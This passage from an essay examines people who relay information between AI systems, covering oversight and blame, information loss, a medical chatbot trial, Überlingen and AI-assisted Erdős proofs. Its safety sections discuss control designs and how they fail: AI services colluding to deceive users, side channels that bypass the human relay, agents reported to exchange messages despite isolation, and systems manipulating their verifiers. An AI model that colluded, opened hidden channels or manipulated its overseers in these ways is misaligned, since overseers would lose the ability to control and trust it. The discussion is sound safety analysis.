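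After Three Mile Island, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But others had designed a control room that hid the water level, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that eventually blocked. These people had more control over the conditions of the accident than the night shift did, but received less news coverage.

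Green describes a more recent case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The investigators should have checked the match properly, but the chief's department chose to give them a system that, by his own admission, was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

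A relay is exposed to this kind of blame because she handles every result. If the chemist's solvent injures someone, the log will record that she typed in the structure and passed on the score. She may also have had real control, since she could have run another test or refused to continue. She comes closest to Elish's description when she has to forward results she can't evaluate, at a pace someone else sets.

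#### What defenders can reply

Defenders of oversight rules can point to Allegheny County, where staff corrected many of the program's errors. They can add, and Green agrees, that decisions about individuals should take account of circumstances that rule-makers did not foresee. If operators get the blame for systems they can't control, one remedy is to give them more control. Article 14 does this, at least formally, by giving them the power to override or stop the system.

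Green would keep human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for important decisions, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before it starts. The remaining disagreement is about who has to prove what, and Green has the better case. The Allegheny result shows that oversight can work in one office with one program, whereas the laws he surveyed rely on it for many programs and seldom require evidence about any of them.

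Legal responsibility could stop being a reason to keep people as the link if the law placed it elsewhere. Corporate law already holds a firm liable as a single entity, so a court need not identify the employee at fault. Tomašev and colleagues suggest something similar for groups of AI agents, and would also tie each agent's digital identity to a verified legal owner. An injured person would then have someone to sue even if no person linked the agents.

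### Separation as a safety measure

The last reason, unlike the others, is that the gap between systems is valuable in itself. A fault or harmful plan in one system is less likely to spread if no system can reach the others or the outside world.

#### Many services and no single agent

Much of the early writing on advanced AI imagined one superintelligent agent with long-term goals. Such an agent would have reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, because both would help it achieve its goals, whatever they were. Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* proposes instead a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. Together they could do everything people wanted from the single agent, including building new services.

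Drexler starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He observes that a brilliant system might therefore have a very small goal, although people usually take the idea as a warning that its goal might be terrible. A translation program finishes its job when it has translated the sentence, however much knowledge of the world it has. Acquiring resources for the long term would only waste effort, and developers who train the program for efficiency will tend to remove such behaviour. Drexler then argues that large undertakings break down into similarly limited tasks. Asking users what they want, choosing systems, supplying them with computing power and monitoring the results can each be a separate service with an end point.

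Drexler argues that collusion among the services to deceive their users is fragile when there are many systems, when they differ in their training and information, and when a single defector can expose the rest. He would have several systems propose answers and several others criticise them. Suppose each of five critics has an even chance of exposing a deceptive answer. If they fail independently, about 3 per cent of deceptive answers get past all five. If they are copies of one model and always fail together, 50 per cent do. Tomašev and colleagues expect that many agents may be copies of a single model, so the higher figure is a serious possibility.

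In Drexler's proposal, people have a smaller role than they would as a relay between services. They set goals, give advice and monitor, while the services can call one another directly. He presents the design as a way to ease the problem of controlling advanced AI, but not to solve it.

#### Insulating a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a similar picture but warn that a group of limited agents might together reach general intelligence before any single system does, possibly without anyone noticing at first. Their example is a financial report that none of the agents involved could write alone. One agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and the agent that assigned the work assembles the result.

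One proposal has four layers of protection, the first of which includes insulating the agents from outside systems. Agents would trade services in a market cut off from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. Outside data would come in only through approved gateways. A person would verify the agents' code, payments and messages before they could affect a real system. Barriers inside the market would also limit how agents interact, for example by stopping an agent that runs code from directly calling one that reads data.

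Most of this is the approval layout on a large scale, since agents within the same part of the market deal with each other directly and people approve what leaves the market. The proposal is untested. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a "leakage problem": the market has economic value only if it can affect the world, but every channel for doing so is also a way out. They add that a very capable system might manipulate the people who verify its outputs, or produce more outputs than they can verify.

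#### When the person is not the only channel

Separation protects people only if the person is the only channel between the systems. Suppose the chemist's employer keeps her two programs apart for safety but lets both read and write files in the same folder. Either program could leave something there for the other, and she wouldn't notice it by checking her own handovers. Systems may not need a shared folder to coordinate. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages.

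An organisation that relies on a human relay for safety therefore has to look for every other route between its components, and look again whenever it adds a tool or a shared database. It also has to give the relay time to read and understand what she passes on. If she pastes in text she hasn't read, any hidden instruction in it reaches the next system just as it would over a direct connection. Competitors that have removed the person will be faster, so the organisation will be under pressure to cut her reading time first.

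## What is lost and added when a person carries information

A person who passes information between AI systems will change it, even if she has time to read all of it. When the chemist told the language model that two candidates looked harmful to the liver, she left out the toxicity scores. She could also have added information of her own, such as the workshop's poor ventilation. Judging whether she is a good link requires weighing what she leaves out against what she adds.

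### Where a result can change

A result carried from component A to component B is handed over twice, first from A to a person and then from the person to B. She reads the result, selects what matters, restates it and enters it into B. After B answers, she reports back to A or to whoever wanted the work done. Each of these steps has a typical error.

Readers can misinterpret results that look familiar. Toxicologists often describe a poison by its LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals, so a lower figure means a more dangerous compound. A chemist who assumes that a higher figure is worse will rank her candidates in reverse order.

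The most common error in choosing what to pass on is leaving something out. Suppose the toxicity program rejects two compounds and marks a third as too unlike its training data for a reliable prediction. If the chemist passes on only the two rejections, the language model gets no warning about the third. Her message looks complete, so nobody asks what is missing.

People can change the meaning of a result when they restate it. If a program predicts a 60 per cent chance that a compound will damage the liver, and the person passing this on says that the compound damages the liver, they have presented a prediction as a fact. Mathematicians run the same risk when they turn an informal proof into a formal one, because the formal version may prove a slightly different statement.

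The person carrying a message sometimes makes mistakes when she enters it. The names 1,1,1-trichloroethane and 1,1,2-trichloroethane differ by one digit but belong to different compounds, and a toxicity program will score whichever one she enters.

People tend to report results back late or not at all. A chemist might get a failing score for a compound, move on to the next job without passing the result to the language model, and later find the model still proposing close relatives of that compound.

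### A limit on what gets through

Information theory puts a ceiling on how much of A's output can reach B. It measures uncertainty in bits. If X can take several values, each with probability p(x), its uncertainty is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely values has three. The *mutual information* between an unknown X and a message M, written I(X;M), is the average amount by which seeing M reduces the uncertainty about X.

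Let X be A's output, M the person's message and Y the input that B works from. The *data-processing inequality* is then:

if X → M → Y, then I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;M)

The arrows mean that B's input (Y) depends on A's output (X) only through the person's message (M). If so, B's input cannot carry more information about A's output than the message does, whatever happens to the message afterwards.

Suppose the toxicity program assigns each compound one of eight equally likely grades, so that a grade carries three bits. The chemist reports only whether a compound is in the better or the worse half. Her message carries one bit, and someone who has only that message can guess the exact grade correctly at most one time in four. If she also types the wrong word one time in ten, the message carries about 0.53 bits. Even a far more capable language model would not raise this figure.

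The ceiling holds only if the person's message is the only connection between the toxicity program and the language model. A model that can look the compound up in a database, or that learned about it in training, may have information that overlaps with the program's output. The inequality also measures only the amount of information, and losing some of it is not always harmful. The model may do well with "avoid this family of compounds" and badly with 40 pages of raw output.

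The case for a human relay rests on a different quantity, which is information about the problem itself. Call the right answer T. If the chemist does nothing but reword the program's output, then T → X → M, and the same inequality gives I(T;M) ≤ I(T;X). Her message can't contain more about the right answer than the program's output did. But if she has some knowledge K that the program lacks, her message can draw on both, and the limit becomes

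I(T;M) ≤ I(T;X,K)

which can be higher. Say that exactly one of eight solvents will suit the workshop, and that each is equally likely at the outset. The program's output narrows the field to four, which is one bit of information about the answer. The chemist knows that two of those four need better ventilation than the workshop has. A message naming the remaining two carries two bits, twice what the program supplied.

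A person who restates a program's output loses the advantage of adding her own knowledge if she leaves out more than she adds. She can avoid this by sending the full output with her own note attached.

### Patients and chatbots

A large medical trial measured what people lose when they carry information to an AI system and back. Each person consulted a single chatbot, as in the advice layout, but did much of what a relay does. Participants had a written description of a problem, chose what to tell the chatbot, and then had to turn its replies into an answer.

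For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about ordinary patients, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised the scenarios until they agreed which of five options, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, was best in each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

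Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose an action and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups had a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. An answer on conditions counted as right if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

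The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent.

The control group and the chatbot groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, and participants in all groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The control group was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, though the abstract says only that chatbot users were "no better than the control group". The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users were right one time in three, the control group would be right about 47 per cent of the time.

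On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. That is a fair conclusion about working out what might be wrong, but the trial found no clear difference in deciding what to do about it.

#### Two places where information went missing

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see roughly where the losses happened.

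| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Averaged over the models, the rate at which a relevant condition was named fell from about 95 per cent to 69 per cent when a user described the case, and then to below 34.5 per cent in the user's own answer. The second drop was larger, even though the correct information was already on the user's screen. At best, about half of the users whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition went on to name one.

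The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of these were correct. The users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. Picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random would have given about 34 per cent, so the users' choices were only slightly better than chance.

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's likely replies.

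The models also made errors. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on one term that was not central to the case; in one of these, the term was "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

Two users given the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, described it to a chatbot in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot advised the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. The first had left that detail out, and a person without medical training could easily have taken it for background. The failure was partly the chatbot's, because it could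 have asked how the headache began.

A few users handled the exchange well. In a scenario about kidney pain, the model misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the user steered it to a correct conclusion. Another user seems to have deliberately held back some information to test the model's suggestions against it. By contrast, two users talked about the chatbot as if it were a person when explaining their decisions, and one of them remarked that it had seemed confident.

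#### Why artificial patients did not predict the result

Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients because recruiting volunteers is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in the patient's role, instructing it to use lay language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right action 57.3 per cent, both well above the rates for human participants.

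The artificial patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their scores predicted human scores only weakly for choice of action and not at all for conditions. A likely reason is that one model given the same instructions keeps and drops much the same details every time, whereas people differ in what they think is worth mentioning. Exam-style medical questions predicted human scores no better. On some scenarios, a model scored above 80 per cent on matching exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent.

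#### How far the result carries over

The study's data were collected between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. A model that asks better questions should recover some of the information users leave out. How much information is lost between the model's answer and the user depends more on how clearly the model ranks its suggestions and how carefully people read them.

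The participants were also not ill, and as members of the public they were unfamiliar with the subject. A chemist relaying toxicity results would probably recognise more of the details that matter. The trial's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well she would do, but she too would have to choose what to pass on and what to believe.

### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

An air accident in 2002 shows what can happen when the report back comes too late. The equipment was fixed-rule automation, not AI, and one of the two sources of advice was a person. But one party could learn of the system's advice only if somebody passed it on.

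On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft from Bergamo to Brussels collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

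Each had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if a collision threatens, issues a *resolution advisory*, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The advisories in the two aircraft complement each other, so that if one crew should climb, the other should descend. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
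|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev crew start down; TCAS advises them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report that they are descending on TCAS advice |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

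The direct link between the two TCAS units worked, because the advisories were complementary. But no automatic link sent them to the ground, so the controller could learn of an advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio. No report reached him in time.

The Boeing's copilot had just left his seat, so the captain was flying alone when the advisory came. He began the descent at once, as the procedures required. By the time he could report it, the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency, so the message went out 23 seconds after the advisory. Both Boeing pilots started speaking at the same time, which garbled the first words. During the rest of the message, a third aircraft called on another frequency. The controller, who was covering two workstations alone, told investigators that he had not noticed the message.

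The controller might have seen the Boeing's descent on radar, but the display updated only every 12 seconds and did not show the change clearly until 21:35:24. He also told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was ahead to the right, at two o'clock, when it was to the left, at ten o'clock. He gave its height as 36,000 feet, although it had already descended to about 35,600.

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. When the controller repeated his instruction, the crew stopped discussing it and continued to descend. The investigators list two immediate causes of the accident, the crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS advisory and the controller's late recognition of the conflict.

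Faster reporting to the controller might have helped prevent the collision, but the crew would still not have known which instruction to follow. The controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after the advisory. TCAS allows a pilot five seconds to start responding, which leaves almost no time for a spoken report. An automatic signal could have reached the controller soon enough to stop him from repeating the instruction, but not soon enough to prevent the original one, which he had finished giving as the advisory sounded. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if he had not already told them to descend.

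#### The rule that changed

Some guidance on this already existed. In an August 2002 letter to governments, the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO (2002), pointed to training objectives from 1997 under which pilots who received conflicting instructions should follow the advisory. The letter also cited a rule that controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports a manoeuvre on TCAS advice, but a controller who had not heard the report could not know to apply it.

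Other documents were less clear. The BFU found that the Tupolev's operating manual called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions and described responses to advisories as recommendations. Yet the same manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory.

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the agency tightened its procedures while the investigation into Überlingen was still under way. The immediate prompt was a report on an earlier near-collision, over Japan in January 2001, in which a controller's instruction had also conflicted with an advisory and a crew had manoeuvred the wrong way. Under the amended text, pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless that would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre opposite to the advisory. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory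 (RA)* contains the same requirement.

The new rule settles in advance which source takes priority, so safety no longer depends on a successful handover in the last half-minute. It makes sense to give TCAS priority because its advisories come in matched pairs, and a crew that disobeys one may fly into the path of a crew that obeys the other.

A person relaying results between AI systems could use a similar rule when there is no time to reconcile them. The chemist might decide beforehand to drop any compound that the toxicity program rejects, even if the language model strongly recommends it. This would make sense only if the toxicity program predicts toxicity more reliably than the language model, which she would have to establish first.

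The spoken report has proved hard to replace. The BFU recommended developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. Simulations in Langen, Germany, confirmed that this was feasible, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014), but did not establish what controllers should do with the information or whether it improved safety. The aviation safety reference article *RA Downlink* (SKYbrary, 2025) states that controllers typically know about advisories only when, and if, pilots report them.

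### Making handovers more reliable

#### Fixed forms

Hospitals have tested whether a fixed format for handovers reduces errors when doctors pass patients to other doctors at the end of a shift, with no AI system involved. The best-known format is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates what she has heard.

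Starmer, Spector and colleagues compared error rates in nine hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff program for doctors in training (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014). Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Unpreventable harm barely changed, which suggests that the later patients were not simply easier to treat.

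The study had no comparison group over the same period, so other improvements may have contributed. The hospitals introduced the form together with training and a campaign to encourage its use, and the study can't separate the effects of the three. Six of the nine hospitals had a significant reduction when analysed individually.

A form mainly helps prevent omissions, because an empty field is easier to notice than a missing sentence. The chemist's form might have fields for the result with its units, the program's stated uncertainty, anything she left out and anything she added. The separate field for additions would also let a later reader tell her knowledge from the program's output. The form would do little to prevent misreadings, since she could still copy a number she misunderstood into the correct field.

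#### Sending the original as well

If the message includes A's complete output, none of that output is lost when the person summarises it. I(X;M) then rises to H(X), and the message also contains what she adds from her own knowledge.

In the chatbot trial, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the complete scenario, compared with 69 per cent when they relied on users' descriptions of it. This gives a rough idea of what passing on the original text could gain, but the comparison is not exact, because the researchers asked the models a direct question in the first case, while users held a free conversation in the second. Passing on the original text also suits someone relaying information between two AI systems better than it suits real patients, because the relay usually has that text and patients have no written scenario to paste in.

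A person can't send the original if the second component can't read it, as with the chemist's toxicity program, which accepts only structures. Sending it may also break the confidentiality rules that are the reason a person carries information between the systems. It also would not reduce the larger loss in the trial, which occurred when people turned the model's replies into their own answer.

#### Read-back

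In a *read-back*, the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can correct it. Pilots do this with controllers' instructions, and doctors who follow I-PASS do something similar in its last step. A relay can get a read-back from a language model by asking it to restate the problem before starting work.

Read-back catches errors in transmission, but it can't show that the original message was right. Over Überlingen, the Tupolev crew did not acknowledge the controller's first instruction aloud. He repeated it, as a careful sender should, and they acknowledged it immediately. The exchange confirmed that they had understood him, but he still did not know that TCAS had advised them to climb.

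The patient who left out the word "suddenly" would have had the same trouble, because a chatbot could have repeated his message perfectly and he would have found nothing to correct. To catch an omission, the relay has to compare B's restatement with A's original output, not with her own message, or B can ask for what is missing. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

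## Mathematicians passing proofs between two AI systems

A program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, whereas a read-back can't show that a message was right. Mathematicians and hobbyists now carry arguments from a language model to a formal prover. Their work is the best-documented true relay between AI systems, and they have published many of the resulting forum discussions, proof files and papers.

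### The two components

The language model proposes an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, which can be convincing even when it has a gap. The formal prover writes a version in Lean, a formal language with a program, called the kernel, that checks proofs. In the cases below, the prover is Harmonic's Aristotle. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), whose proof code comes largely from Aristotle, describes its basic task. A user supplies a Lean file in which some lemmas (intermediate results) are stated but not proved, and Aristotle tries to write the missing proofs without changing anything else. Aristotle can also start from a prose argument.

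This resembles the usual split between proposing and verifying, except that the kernel, not Aristotle, does the verifying. Aristotle writes a proof, which may differ from the one it received.

### Erdős Problem 728

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website where anyone can comment.

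Problem 728 is about factorials (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). The goal is to find how far a + b can exceed n while a!·b! still divides n!·(a + b − n)!. For example, with a = 6, b = 5 and n = 10, the excess is 1, and 6!·5! goes into 10!·1! 42 times. Without further conditions the problem is trivial, because a = b = n makes the two products equal and gives an excess of n. The answer therefore depends on which conditions Erdős intended, which the version on the website left unclear.

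Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model made little progress when they told it nobody had the answer, so they learned to make each problem sound easier than it was. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced that a language model had solved Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

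Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, gives the dates of their next attempt:

- **4 January 2026:** Barreto announced a formal proof of Problem 728. He had run Aristotle on an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. Forum participants discussed what Erdős had meant and agreed that this was only a partial result.
- **5 January:** Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had settled on. The model answered that it could, and he ran Aristotle again on the new argument.
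- **6 January:** Aristotle produced a formal proof of the intended version. Another participant, Boris Alexeev, then ran Aristotle on that proof to simplify it.

The final theorem shows that the excess can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. More exactly, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many triples (a, b, n) have an excess between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Both a and b must lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for a fixed ε between 0 and ½, which rules out the trivial case a = b = n.

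The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the excess. The problem then reduces to whether the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, a prime p divides C(2m, m) as many times as there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 + 5 produces two carries in binary, and 2 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice. The proof then uses a counting argument to find an m that produces many carries in the base of every small prime at once, while none of the k numbers after m is divisible by an unusually high power of any of those primes.

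### Whether "autonomous" is the right word

Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, was a little more cautious. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* quotes him as saying that ChatGPT solved it "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback.

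GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the mathematical argument. Barreto said that the second attempt did not use a person's mathematical observation, although some participants had thought it did. Tao supported the claim of autonomy. Aristotle supplied the formal proof and, according to The Decoder, corrected some minor errors while producing it.

People did almost everything else. Erdős asked the question and Barreto chose it. Each of the two rounds took at least four handovers: a question to the language model, its argument, the input to Aristotle and the Lean proof. A program could have made most of these transfers, but it would have had more trouble deciding which question Erdős had meant, as forum participants did between the rounds. Without that decision, the process would have ended on 4 January with a valid proof of the wrong version. People also searched the literature for an earlier solution and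 found none, and Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean proof back into readable mathematics.

"Autonomous" therefore fairly describes how the argument was found, but is misleading about the whole process. The argument also owed much to earlier mathematicians. Barreto himself stresses this in a Google DeepMind paper he co-wrote, Feng, Trinh and colleagues' *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), which describes the solution as apparently inspired by the work of the number theorist Carl Pomerance. When forum participants asked Pomerance about it, he replied that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his own argument, and he soon did. Sothanaphan points to real differences between the two, such as letting k grow with n, where Pomerance's earlier work kept it fixed. This debt is a reason to call the result modest, but not to deny that the model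 found it, since human mathematicians also build on each other's work.

Barreto did not need to be an expert in the field to relay proofs between the two systems, much as Friedel did not need to be a strong chess player. But someone must be able to judge the result. Price told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, and he has relied on Barreto to help him find mathematicians who can.

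### Problem 650 and the repaired proof

Given any 100 positive whole numbers and any interval twice as long as the largest of them, we can try to match each number with a multiple of itself inside the interval, using each multiple only once. Problem 650 is to find how many matches are always possible. Earlier results showed that the answer for 100 numbers is between 10 and 20. Van Doorn, Li and Tang showed in *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples* (2026) that it is exactly 20. For m numbers, with m at least 4, the answer is 2√m rounded up.

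The mathematicians got the proof strategy from GPT-5.4 Pro, gave the draft to Aristotle and received a complete Lean proof. They noticed only afterwards that the draft was wrong. The draft divided the interval in half and assigned each number a pair of its own multiples, one from each half. This argument works only if no two numbers get the same pair, but its rule could assign the same pair twice in one case, when the interval begins at a multiple of the largest number.

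This confused the three mathematicians, because the kernel had already accepted the formal proof. They translated the 1,116-line Lean file back into ordinary mathematics to see what had happened. Aristotle had repaired the proof without any notice, using a different rule that worked in the special case. They adopted the repair in their paper.

The repair was helpful, but it shows how someone passing proofs between systems can draw the wrong conclusion from a successful check. If the three had published the model's draft with a note that Lean had verified the theorem, the note would have been true even though the printed proof was wrong. A reader reusing the faulty step in another problem would have had no warning.

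### What a checked proof certifies

The kernel certifies that a formal statement has a valid proof. It doesn't check whether the proof follows the argument the person sent to the prover, or whether the statement is the one people care about. In Problem 650 the statement was right but the argument had changed, and the first round of Problem 728 produced a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one.

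Some faulty statements are hard to spot even for someone who reads Lean. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Erdős Problem 1196, which sets an upper bound on certain infinite sums. Lean's mathematical library assigns the value 0 to any infinite sum that doesn't converge. The first formal statement therefore held even for sums that grow without limit, since 0 is below the bound. A human reader would have assumed that the sums converge. The study's multi-agent system for formalising papers detected the fault and added the missing condition.

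Faulty statements can also be overrepresented among the successes, because they are often easier to prove. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on conjectures about number sequences, considers this likely for its own collection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are faulty, and a prover can prove half of those but only 2 per cent of the other 950. It will then prove 25 faulty statements and 19 sound ones. However, people reviewed all 44 conjectures from the same collection that an earlier system had resolved and found no faulty statements.

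A person who relays a proof can at least read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, but even experts may disagree about it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), critics disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. Translating the whole proof back by hand, as the three mathematicians did with Problem 650, would also be far harder at that length.

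### How often it works

Most announcements of solved problems don't mention how many attempts failed. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems to correct this. In January 2026 it showed a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent, with most of the successes on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The figure covers AI attempts in general, so it doesn't measure how often attempts succeed when a mathematician passes an AI system's proof to a formal prover.

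Feng and colleagues give a much more detailed account of their failures. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's website. Aletheia checks its own answers in prose, and 212 of them passed as potentially correct. Human mathematicians then reached a clear verdict on 200:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
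| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

A single agent proposed and screened the answers before people assessed them, so this was not a relay. But the 50 misread problems show what a formal check would miss. If someone had formalised every problem as Aletheia read it, a perfect checker would have rejected the 137 flawed answers and could have accepted all the others. Nearly four in five of the accepted answers would then have addressed the wrong question. Zhang and colleagues cite the 6.5 per cent figure and write that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. Such a proof would close most of it, but closing the rest requires an accurate formal statement of the problem.

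Many of the misreadings came from an incomplete handover. Bloom's website explains its conventions for technical terms with several accepted meanings, but nobody had given these conventions to Aletheia. Other problems had lost a condition when someone copied them, and sometimes Erdős had made the mistake himself. In Problem 75, the website accurately reproduced his wording, which didn't match the question he meant to ask.

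Of the 13 answers that were correct for the intended problem, only four seemed to be new. The other nine problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had pointed to five of these solutions and seemed to have rediscovered the other four. An earlier version of the paper counted five new solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, partly because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only located. The four new ones are about 0.6 per cent of the problems attempted. Feng and colleagues found that checking correctness took less effort than checking the literature and the intended meaning, two tasks that a formal prover does not help with.

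Formalising can fail too. Zhang and colleagues gave Aristotle two recent research papers on Erdős problems, and it failed on both after tens of hours. Their own system formalised all seven theorems they had chosen from those papers. Because they built that system and chose the test, the comparison is weak evidence about which system is better, but the two failures show that Aristotle can't formalise every argument it receives.

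Some users skip human judgement entirely. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages after asking an AI to write the proof, check it and produce the text. He thinks no human has read these papers or ever will.

### Open problems without a relay

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) tested AI models on open problems with nobody carrying arguments between systems. The research organisation Epoch AI ran the test. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August, looking for problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could draft an argument, formalise it, revise it after errors, and consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

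People decided what counted as a solution before the models started. They took 50 of the formal statements from a public library, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which software had written. A separate program accepted a proof only if it proved or disproved exactly the given statement. In Problem 728, by contrast, participants had decided what counted as a solution only after seeing the first answer.

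A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, proving one and disproving the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more, including a disproof of Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. These further attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test.

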